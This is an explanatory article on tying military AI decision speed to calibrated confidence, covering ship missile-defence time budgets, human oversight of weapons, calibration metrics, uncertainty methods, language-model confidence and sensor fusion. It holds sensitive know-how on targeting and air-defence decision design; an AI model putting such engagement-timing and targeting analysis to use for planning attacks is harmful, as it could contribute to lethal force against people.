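# Tying Machine Decision Speed to Confidence in Military Systems

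## What it means to tie machine speed to confidence

Confidence-gated speed means designing a military system so that the time or number of checks before an action depends on the system's confidence in its answer. The system acts quickly when its evidence is strong, and gathers more evidence or passes the case to a person when it is weak. This applies to systems that identify or recommend targets and to systems that warn of an attack.

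Interest in tying machine speed to confidence has grown because artificial intelligence (AI) now produces targets faster than staffs can examine them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that such targeting may be too fast for humans to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists fabricated outputs and misclassifications among AI's weaknesses, and these errors reach commanders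 already under stress and short of time.

A ship under missile attack is a harder test of tying machine speed to confidence than a headquarters planning strikes on fixed sites, because the ship can't take another hour to decide. The headquarters often can, since it largely sets its own pace.

### The time budget of a ship under attack

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until late in its flight. The engineering reference RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar* gives the greatest distance at which the radar can see it:

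R = √(2 · Rₑ · k · h_radar) + √(2 · Rₑ · k · h_target)

Here Rₑ is the earth's radius (6,371 km), k is about 4/3 and corrects for the atmosphere bending radar beams slightly downward, and the two h values are the heights of the antenna and the missile above the sea. For an antenna at 30 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the formula's two terms are 22.6 km and 9.2 km, so the missile crosses the horizon 31.8 km away.

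*Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text for US Navy fire controlmen, describes anti-ship missiles in two speed classes, Mach 0.9 and above Mach 2. At sea level those speeds are roughly 306 and 680 metres per second, so a missile takes 104 or 47 seconds to travel from the horizon to the ship. The crew's time budget, the interval between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work, is shorter because the interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose, for illustration, that the interceptor averages 700 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 2 km away so that debris does not strike the ship. Suppose also that the crew wants to check whether the first shot worked, which takes 5 seconds, and fire again if it did not.

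| | Mach 0.9 missile | Mach 2 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to impact | 104 s | 47 s |
| Latest launch, one shot only | 94 s | 41 s |
| Latest first launch that still leaves a second shot | 83 s | 25 s |

A crew that spends 30 seconds making sure therefore loses its second shot against the faster missile. Navies call the two-shot sequence shoot-look-shoot. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) found that defences at the time could manage it in few combinations of speed, altitude and radar visibility. Defenders could fire only once at some missiles then in service, and might not be able to fire at the hardest ones, launched from a cluttered coast.

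The times in the table are also generous to the defender, because they assume the radar detects the missile at the horizon. A radar may not detect a missile with a small signature until it is closer, and at Mach 2 every kilometre of late detection shortens the warning by a second and a half. A higher radar gives more warning. The National Research Council wanted ships to have an elevated sensor, and by the same formula a radar at 1,000 metres would detect the missile at about 140 km, nearly three and a half minutes before impact.

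The ship must do everything in these seconds, from forming a track (a moving object as the sensor system follows and labels it) to firing. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne calls the interval from detection to missile launch the reaction time. Near a coast, where warning is shortest, dense airline and merchant traffic makes it harder to tell hostile tracks from neutral ones. Ousborne proposed that operators manage the weapons through rules they set beforehand, instead of reacting to each threat as it appeared. Operators still exercise judgement under this approach, but they do so hours earlier and about a class of cases.

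### From evidence to action

Confidence-gated speed adds a condition to those rules. Sensors supply evidence about a track: its speed, height, course, radar emissions, and whether it answers IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code). The system uses this evidence to estimate its confidence, the probability that its own answer is right. Methods for estimating it range from correcting one model's scores to comparing the answers of several models. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader quantity called machine self-confidence, which is a system's assessment of its own competence at a task.

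The system then compares its confidence with a threshold, the level of evidence at which it may act or dismiss the case. It acts if its confidence is above the threshold, within whatever permission its commanders have given it. Otherwise, it can wait for more evidence or defer, which means passing the case to a person. If time runs out while the evidence is still inconclusive, the system uses a fallback that somebody must have chosen in advance.

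The last link is the explanation to the operator. A message such as "no IFF reply, and the two radars disagree about altitude" is more useful to a watch officer than "low confidence" alone, because it suggests what to check. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, makes a similar recommendation that each anomaly in a system's logic, sensing or behaviour should produce a signal that a person can recognise early enough to respond before consequences follow.

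Such a design lengthens the interval before action without slowing the computer. The system can watch the same track for longer, perhaps through a few more radar sweeps. It can also check something new, such as an infrared camera or another ship's radar, and some of these checks can run in parallel, adding almost no time. Or it can ask for a person's approval, which usually takes longest because the person has to notice the request and understand the case before judging it. If that takes 20 seconds per track, a single operator can handle one Mach 2 missile within the 41-second budget, but not four arriving together. Ousborne was already describing manufacturers who advertised near-simultaneous arrival.

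Some systems need a person's approval for each action (a human "in the loop"). Others give the person only a veto (a human "on the loop"), so the weapon can fire if the person does nothing. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that the veto fails at machine speed because any action the system completes before a human can intervene is, in practice, an action without authority. An operator who needs 20 seconds to understand a track has no real veto over a system with a 10-second countdown. Oversight can also fail more slowly. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, which sets out levels of autonomy and the human role at each, associates supervisory autonomy, where people oversee and may intervene, with passive monitoring and shallower engagement. It proposes structured intervention points with enforced reviews. A confidence threshold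 could supply such points by requiring a person's attention when the evidence is weak instead of all the time.

### Two kinds of error, and what a confidence figure means

Any rule that ties machine speed to confidence involves a tradeoff between two errors. One is a false engagement, in which the system fires at something that is not a lawful or intended target. The other is a missed threat, in which it fails to act in time against a real attack.

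The frigate USS *Stark* suffered the second in May 1987. According to the chronology on the naval history site Station HYPO, an Iraqi Mirage fired an Exocet missile at the ship from 22.5 nautical miles at 21:07, two minutes before impact. The forward lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. At 21:08 the crew was hailing the aircraft by radio, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons put its last-ditch gun system on standby. At 21:09 the lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody relayed the report to that officer, and the missile hit seconds later. The crew spent most of the available time questioning the pilot while there was better evidence elsewhere on the ship. A rule that made the system gather more evidence might have helped, but one that only gave the crew more time to decide would not have.

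Given the same evidence, a higher confidence threshold produces fewer false engagements but more missed threats. Only better evidence reduces both, and it usually takes time to collect. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each type of error would cause and whether the confidence figure is reliable.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated system labels 100 tracks hostile at 90% confidence, about 90 of them are hostile. Calibration differs from accuracy because a system can be right 95% of the time and still be badly calibrated if it assigns 99.9% confidence to every case.

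The commonest way to misread strong evidence is to forget the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile to begin with. Suppose that 1 track in 100 is hostile and, for simplicity, that all the others are friendly. The system observes a pattern of speed, course and emissions that is 950 times likelier to come from a hostile track than from a friendly one. That sounds conclusive. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds before the evidence by this likelihood ratio:

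1/99 × 950 ≈ 9.6

Odds of 9.6 to 1 are a probability of about 91%. Counting tracks shows why. Among 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are friendly. If the pattern appears in 95% of hostile tracks and 0.1% of friendly ones, a ratio of 950, it matches 95 hostile tracks and about 10 friendly ones, so about 91% of matches are hostile. A ship that fired on every match would shoot at about 10 friendly aircraft and let five attackers through.

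The probability that a track is hostile depends heavily on the base rate. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of just under 49%. If half are hostile, it gives 99.9%. This matters for systems that learn from examples, because a training set may well contain equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks. A system trained on such a set would report 99.9% on the evidence above, but in waters where 1 track in 100 is hostile, it would be right 91% of the time. A confidence figure that was well calibrated in testing can therefore be wrong in use, even if the sensors work properly and the enemy's equipment has not changed.

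By the same arithmetic, waiting for a second, independent check can change the decision. If the check gives a result that is ten times as likely from a hostile track as from a friendly one, the probability that the track is hostile rises from 91% to 99%. If the result is instead ten times as likely from a friendly track, the probability falls to 49%, and there is no longer a case for firing. Independence matters because two radars fooled by the same decoy provide little more evidence than one.

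Few of these doubts apply to the Mach 2 missile. No airliner crosses the sea at that speed and a height of five metres, so the likelihood ratio is enormous and a confidence-gated system would act almost at once. Ambiguous tracks tend to be slower, such as an aircraft that may be turning to attack or just changing course. They also often leave more time to decide, which is a large part of the design's appeal. The *Stark* shows the danger of relying too heavily on that extra time, because once the ambiguous aircraft fired, the ship had only two minutes to respond.

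Not every military question has an answer against which to calibrate confidence. *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), an Army War College article, accepts calibration as one ground for trusting systems that describe current conditions, as in targeting or logistics. It finds such indicators least helpful for plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent, which nobody can verify in advance and which may remain in dispute afterwards. By that distinction, calibration is more useful for identifying a track's aircraft type than for judging whether the pilot means to fire.

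### The proposal as its advocates put it

The plainest recent statement of the problem is Oktenli's *Military AI*, an article distributed by the syndication service Real Clear Wire in 2026. It opens with an operator who sees a recommendation to engage, marked 87%. Oktenli argues that people tend to defer to such a figure and sometimes abandon a correct judgement because the machine disagreed. The record then shows that a human approved the strike, although the machine in effect decided it. He argues that better training will not fix this because the operator lacks the information needed to interpret the number. The 87% is meaningful within the range of situations in which engineers validated the system but means almost nothing outside it, and the screen looks the same in both cases.

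Oktenli therefore wants every confidence figure to come with the conditions under which it holds. He also wants the system's authority to act alone to "contract toward the human automatically" when calibrated confidence falls below what the stakes demand or when the situation drifts outside the tested range. The second trigger is needed because the confidence figure may itself be wrong on unfamiliar input. Procurement officials could write both triggers into a contract and audit them, which they cannot do with an instruction to trust the machine appropriately.

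In the June article, Oktenli rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed because an adversary that did not do the same would gain the advantage in tempo. Oktenli instead proposes that a system's authority vary with what an action affects. A system might reposition or collect more sensor data on its own, while a strike near protected civilian sites would need a person's explicit approval. The operator would face four possible outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold, or abort. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce the limits, so that an enemy who deceived the model could not also remove them.

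A second Modern War Institute article, from August 2026, adds a rule for regaining lost permissions: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." One clean sensor reading should not restore the authority to fire after thirty seconds of corrupted ones. The weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so it may still navigate or keep following a track. Part of this is already American policy. As Oktenli points out, under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a system that cannot complete an engagement within its constraints of time, place and environment should end the engagement or seek further operator input. The directive does not tie that duty to a calibrated confidence figure.

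It is less clear how far existing weapons already do what he asks. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research abstract for the US defence research agency DARPA, Oktenli asserts that no fielded system adjusts its authority in proportion to trust in its inputs. But he is pitching for funding and lists four provisional patents among his credentials, and the details of fielded weapons are often secret.

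The harder problem is choosing the fallback. For high-stakes actions, the June article has the system wait for a limited period and abort if authorisation does not come. That suits a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, because a missed strike can usually be made later. But if a ship has only 41 seconds to respond, aborting means failing to stop the threat. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule for recovering its permissions than a munition near civilians does, and he declines to give a single number for all systems.

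## Measuring how uncertain the machine is

All of these proposals need a confidence figure that means what it appears to mean. A classifier, the program that assigns a track or an image to a type, can be unsure because its evidence is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and a single percentage doesn't show which. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a camera that identifies enemy vehicles. The uncertainty is aleatoric when a picture of a familiar vehicle lacks the features that separate it from a similar one. If the enemy has introduced a new camouflage pattern since the model's training, a picture of a vehicle in that pattern causes epistemic uncertainty.

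Watching for longer through the same sensor reduces only the uncertainty that comes from noise. Suppose a radar measures altitude with a typical random error of 300 metres. If the errors on successive sweeps are independent, averaging nine sweeps cuts the typical error to 100 metres, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. But a model that wasn't trained on the new camouflage will probably make the same mistake on the ninth frame as on the first, and a system that counts nine matching answers as nine independent pieces of evidence will become more confident in the mistake. The system needs information from another source, such as a different kind of sensor or an analyst who has heard about the camouflage.

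In the standard definitions, which Tomsett and colleagues use, more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. More training can't sharpen a blurred picture, for example, but a ship can take another one. A confidence-gated system that can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty may use all its available time on sensor sweeps that add no useful information.

### Raw scores and calibration error

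Most classifiers give each possible label k a raw number z and convert these numbers into figures that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Normally T is 1. If "hostile" has a raw number of 4 and "friendly" has 1, the formula gives hostile 95%. Modern networks' figures are often badly calibrated, so the 95% may not be a reliable probability. The most common fix is temperature scaling. Engineers take labelled cases kept out of training, find the value of T that makes the figures best fit the outcomes, and use it from then on. A T of 2 would lower the 95% to 82%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines such fixes generally as functions, learned from held-out data, that turn a raw confidence into a corrected one.

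Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how much miscalibration remains. Testers sort n cases into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

If a system labels 1,000 tracks at 90% confidence and 780 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.12. If the test contains no other tracks, the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.12, and the system makes 220 errors instead of the expected 100. If the test also includes 3,000 tracks labelled at 60%, of which 1,800 are right, their gap is zero and the ECE of the whole test falls to 0.03. But the tracks labelled at 90% are still right only 78% of the time, and these are the tracks most likely to lead the system to release a weapon.

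ECE also changes with the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. They prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The 1,000 tracks above have a Brier score of 0.186. Labelling every track 78% would have lowered it to 0.172.

Besides good calibration, gating needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones. A system that gave every label a confidence of 78% and was right 78% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would give no reason to spend longer on one track than another. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

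Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared two confidence scores from one small model that answers questions about photographs. One was the percentage the model wrote in its answer, and the other was the average probability it assigned to the words of that answer. On photographs that Ferdous had shrunk and re-enlarged, the written percentage had an AUROC of 0.50 and the internal probability 0.95. Both scores had low calibration error (ECE) in most conditions, so ECE alone would have hidden the difference. The result for these resized photographs rests on only eight wrong answers in 100, though other kinds of damage to the photographs gave similar results.

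*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared images, reports a more extreme case. One model variant reached an ECE of 0.037 because its confidence had collapsed almost everywhere, with nine-tenths of its scores below about 6%. Temperature scaling left the baseline model's ECE unchanged at 0.459.

Any calibration figure also depends on what counts as a right answer. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied infrared detection of people from drones, where a person may fill a box of 4 by 12 pixels. The usual test requires the predicted box and the true box to share at least half of their combined area. If the prediction is two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically, the overlap is 30% and the detection counts as wrong, even though it sits on the person. The same shift on a box of 32 by 96 pixels leaves an overlap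 of 87%. Training the detector to match its confidence to the overlap test raised the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images with the weakest contrast. A military buyer who asks for calibrated confidence also has to specify which claim the confidence refers to, because "there is a vehicle here" and "this vehicle is hostile" can have very different calibration errors.

### Ensembles and evidential learning

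An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. Each model receives the same input, and the ensemble returns the average and spread of their outputs. If five models all give a track a 75% chance of being hostile, the evidence is probably ambiguous. If they give 99%, 98%, 95%, 60% and 23%, the average is still 75%, but the models disagree, evidently because the training data did not determine how to treat such a track. Computing time grows with the number of models. Dropout, a related method that uses fewer resources, runs one network several times with random parts switched off, so it also adds computing time.

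Evidential deep learning tries to get the same information from one pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, zero or more, for each of K labels. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, use it to detect drones and give the standard formulas. The total is S = Σ(e_k + 1), the probability of a label is (e_k + 1)/S, and the uncertainty from lack of evidence is u = K/S. With two labels, this gives:

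| Evidence for hostile | Evidence for friendly | Probability of hostile | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An ordinary classifier could return 50% in both of the last two cases. The track with 50 units of evidence on each side is well observed but ambiguous, and a few more sweeps might settle it. The track with no evidence on either side resembles nothing in the training data, so it needs another kind of sensor or a person.

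The same numbers can be used in subjective logic, a way of reasoning with opinions that include an explicit amount of ignorance. The belief in a label is e_k/S, and the beliefs plus u add up to 1. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose using subjective logic to identify aircraft in combat, with each sensor contributing belief, disbelief and ignorance. Belief can also be assigned to a group of labels. The method in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) can output "bomber or civilian airliner" until more evidence arrives. It also converts each classifier's known error rate into belief that is not assigned to any particular type.

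Subjective logic converts an opinion into a probability by adding the base rate a, weighted by the ignorance u, to the belief: P = belief + a · u. With two units of evidence for hostile and none for friendly, belief and ignorance are both 0.5, so the probability that the track is hostile is 75% if half of all tracks are hostile and 50.5% if 1 in 100 is. *Robust uncertainty representation in human-AI collaboration* (Cassenti and Kaplan, 2021) describes how u shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the base rate affects P less. This is a weakness if the network trained on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, because the evidence reflects that even split and the true base rate corrects it less as evidence grows.

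Results for evidential learning are mixed. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a British-American defence research programme, reports that the method flagged unfamiliar inputs in many applications and that deferring the most uncertain cases raised accuracy, though the tests used simulated and academic data. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, tested it on three sets of drone recordings and found that its uncertainty estimate, u, was of little use as an extra signal. Among confident detections in one set, u separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the plain detection score. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) cites a finding that ensembles, dropout and evidential learning all violate the basic principle that uncertainty from lack of knowledge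 should shrink as training data grow.

Suttorp and colleagues came close to building a confidence-gated system. Their gate was designed to withhold a detection whenever the uncertainty u exceeded a threshold, but it never withheld one. The lowest threshold they tried was 0.05, and u never rose above 0.046 on any frame that reached the gate, including frames where the system was wrong. The two-camera system was fast enough, processing at least 38 frames a second on a data-centre processor. At least 94% of the recorded frames showed a drone, so the network had few examples without one to learn from.

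### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a number. Suppose engineers want the set to contain an aircraft's true type at least 90% of the time. They take 999 labelled tracks that the classifier did not train on and give each a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the true type. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th. If it is 0.85, each future set will include every type to which the classifier gives at least 15%. A track scored as 97% airliner gets the set {airliner}. One scored as 55% bomber, 40% airliner and 5% fighter gets {bomber, airliner}. A confidence-gated system could act when the set has one member and gather more evidence otherwise.

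The method works with any classifier, however badly calibrated. Its 90% guarantee can be proved mathematically from one assumption, that the new tracks and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mixture of cases in no particular order. A new track's strangeness score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900 of 1,000.

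That reasoning applies to a randomly drawn track, not to the particular one on the screen. The guarantee in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) is an average over both test and calibration data, and *ConRad* (2026), which applies the method to medical images, warns that it does not hold for every individual case or subgroup. Suppose that of 1,000 tracks, 900 are ordinary and 100 are hard, perhaps low-flying aircraft near a coast. If the sets contain the true type for 864 of the ordinary tracks and 36 of the hard ones, coverage is 90% overall but only 36% for the hard tracks.

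The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. If the ship moves to waters where half the tracks are hard, coverage drops to 66%, but the sets look the same as before. Recalibrating on local tracks would restore average coverage, but someone would first have to establish what a few hundred of those tracks really were.

The sets can also be too large to act on. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), two versions of the method consistently met targets of 80% and 90%, but their sets typically held two or three labels. A weapon that acted only on single-label sets would hold back in many of those cases.

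### Unfamiliar input

Temperature scaling and conformal sets both assume that new cases resemble old ones, so a system needs a separate way to check that they do. A detector of unfamiliar input takes the same image or track as the classifier and returns a score for how much it differs from the training data, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. This is difficult because each measurement can be ordinary while the combination is not. For an airliner, a speed of 450 knots is familiar and so is a height of 50 metres, but the two together are unfamiliar. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025) note in *phepy* that a model's error on such inputs is potentially unbounded. They built artificial test cases for these detectors because testing them on real data is complicated, partly because there is no clear line between familiar and unfamiliar.

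In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds up from many echoes. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training locations and 22.8% at other locations. The networks had partly learned to identify vehicles by the ground around them. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, a network still named the right type 75.6% of the time at the training locations, and 6.9% elsewhere.

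Changing the viewing angle reduced accuracy similarly. Shaya's networks scored between 83% and 89% at the radar's downward angle used in training, but averaged 57% when that angle changed by 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Accuracy on vehicle types without training images from the new angle was even lower when most other types had them. At a 45-degree difference, it was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. The network mistook most of the vehicles without such images for types it had seen from that angle.

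Shaya measured accuracy but not confidence. A network would stay calibrated across that change of location only if its average confidence fell from about 97% to 23%, and evidence from other sensors suggests that confidence falls much less than accuracy does. In Ferdous's test, severe low light cut accuracy on photographs of food from 99% to 22%, while the model's written confidence stayed at 87%. Its internal probability, which was very useful on other damaged images, also barely changed.

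Rescaling made this worse. On clean images the model was right 99% of the time but its confidence was about 90%, so the fitted correction, a T of 0.5, raised confidence. For a yes-or-no score, this squares the odds, turning 87% into about 98%. In the dark, where most answers were wrong, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

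Milder shifts do less harm. For the infrared stream of Suttorp and colleagues' drone detector, ECE was 0.021 on the recordings used to tune the system and 0.082 on the test recordings. In the hardest cases of thermal crossover, when a drone and its background are at nearly the same temperature, ECE was at least 0.141 for every method they tried. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested road-vehicle detectors on corrupted sensor data and found that rescaled models were calibrated almost as poorly as uncorrected ones. Corrections that also accounted for how common similar inputs were in the training data held up better. That is a reason to build the check for unfamiliar input into the confidence figure, so that such input automatically lowers the figure.

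### What language models say about their own confidence

Language models need separate treatment because militaries already use them in targeting, as US Central Command did with Claude, and because they provide two confidence scores. A user can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. An engineer with access to the model's internals can read the probability of each token, the word or fragment of a word that the model produces at each step. Commercial services often withhold these probabilities, leaving users with only the written percentage.

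*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. A system that ties speed to confidence would therefore hurry the cases that most need checking and delay some that don't. Models designed to reason at length were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on the lifespan questions, against 0.150 for the others.

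Some newer models are well calibrated. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 models, the best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the more recent. An office that replaces one model with a newer or cheaper one can't assume the replacement will be as well calibrated.

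Training can also disturb calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a standard way of improving mathematical reasoning, made models more overconfident. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give better confidence figures. The improvement mostly carried over to new sets of questions, but calibration on those remained difficult.

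Token probabilities also have the weakness that they can change with the prompt even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which of the two scores, written or token, looked better calibrated. A staff officer who rewords a prompt may therefore invalidate a calibration test without changing the model. These experiments mostly used trivia and examination questions with known answers, whereas intelligence reports are seldom so easy to check.

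### Combining sensors

A second sensor is the natural remedy for a doubtful score, provided that the fusion rule, the formula that merges the sensors' opinions, suits the way they fail. Take two sensors that each report 0.8 belief and 0.2 ignorance. Dempster's rule, the classic method, treats them as independent witnesses and multiplies their ignorance. Averaging fusion allows for the possibility that both are reporting the same thing. Discounted fusion, which Suttorp and colleagues used, measures how far the sensors contradict each other and converts the contradiction into ignorance before averaging. Their formulas give:

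| Fusion rule | Both sensors favour hostile | One favours hostile, the other friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | belief 0.96, ignorance 0.04 | belief 0.44 each way, ignorance 0.11 |
| Averaging | belief 0.80, ignorance 0.20 | belief 0.40 each way, ignorance 0.20 |
| Discounted | belief 0.80, ignorance 0.20 | belief 0.14 each way, ignorance 0.71 |

When two sensors flatly contradict each other, combining their reports under Dempster's rule gives a lower ignorance figure than either sensor had alone. A gate that checked only this figure would let the track through, but one that also required high belief in a single label would stop it.

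No rule of this kind detects sensors that agree because they share a fault. In the earlier example, a radar pattern appears in 95% of hostile tracks and 0.1% of friendly ones, and 1 track in 100 is hostile. If two radars err independently, both match one friendly track in a million, and about 1 in 9,000 double matches is friendly. But if a fifth of each radar's false matches come from a common cause that affects both at once, such as an error in a shared database, both match about 1 friendly track in 5,000, and 1 double match in 46 is friendly. A system that assumes independence would still calculate 99.99% confidence when the correct figure is 98%. Adding a third radar with the same fault would raise the calculated confidence further but barely change the correct figure. Shared failures happen in practice, as when several identification systems failed aboard the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*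 before it fired on friendly jets in 2024.

Golovchits and colleagues measured something close to this in a system that used a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver to detect drones. When they degraded the sound and video but left the radio signal clean, Dempster's rule was better calibrated than averaging, with an ECE of 0.091 against 0.254. When they degraded all three, its ECE rose to 0.328, against 0.148 for averaging, and its accuracy fell to 64%, about what a system would score by always answering "drone". An error that large is almost certainly overconfidence, since the favoured answer to a two-way question always has a confidence of at least 50%.

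Suttorp and colleagues found no benefit from discounting, because their infrared and ordinary cameras almost never contradicted each other. Either both detectors found the drone or one found nothing, and the system counted finding nothing as ignorance. Agreement between sensors is only weak evidence that there is no fault, although disagreement is useful evidence that there is one.

### What testing has to establish

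Oktenli wants every confidence figure to come with the conditions under which it holds. To provide them, testers would have to find where those conditions end. For a radar classifier, Shaya's results suggest recording at least the locations, viewing angles and vehicle types in the training library. Shaya recommends publishing the angle gap beside any accuracy figure, along with the scores for images that show only the background and for images that show only the vehicle. A high score on backgrounds alone means the system may fail at the next location. The base rate should also be recorded, because calibration depends on it.

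Calibration has to hold in each of these conditions separately and near the threshold where the system acts, because an average can hide a 12-point gap among the most confident cases. Testing this takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without a single error for each condition. Repeated measurements of the same objects are not independent, so 3,000 radar sweeps of the same ten aircraft are closer to ten cases than to 3,000. Golovchits and colleagues had 1,320 test segments, but these came from only 33 recordings, and the errors clustered in a few of them.

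Testers also have to push the system past its design range, with new vehicle types and with every sensor degraded at once, to see whether confidence falls along with accuracy. They need separate tests for enemy attempts to manipulate the confidence scores. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest that a system notify its operator as it nears the edge of its design range, or that engineers extend that range beyond the conditions they expect. They concede that the edge can be hard to detect, and they call proving that such a range is right an open research question.

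## The rule that decides when to act and when to wait

Even with a reliable confidence figure, a system needs a rule for how long to keep looking at a track. The classic rule comes from weapons testing in the Second World War. An American naval officer complained that tests with a fixed number of rounds wasted ammunition, because an experienced officer could often tell long before the end which of two methods was better. The statistician Abraham Wald took up the problem and designed the sequential probability ratio test in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019). He published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Engineers have since applied the test to radar. *Sequential detection of Markov targets with trajectory estimation* (2008), for example, uses it to detect moving targets over several radar frames.

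### Wald's test

The test chooses between two explanations of the same measurements, here that a track is hostile or that it is friendly. After each radar look, the system takes the measurement x and calculates its log-likelihood ratio:

ln [ P(x if hostile) / P(x if friendly) ]

The system scores each measurement and adds the score to a running total that starts at zero. A measurement that is five times as likely if the track is hostile as if it is friendly scores ln 5, or about +1.6, and one that is five times as likely if the track is friendly scores about −1.6. The system acts if the total reaches an upper threshold, dismisses the track if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another measurement.

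Two error rates set the thresholds. The false-engagement rate α is the share of friendly tracks that commanders will accept engaging by mistake, and the missed-threat rate β is the share of hostile tracks they will accept dismissing:

upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α))

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower rates of both errors needs fewer looks on average than Wald's, whether the track is hostile or friendly. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) illustrates the saving with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. For error rates of 5% each, a test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. Wald's test averages about 138 if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased, though a single run can take much longer.

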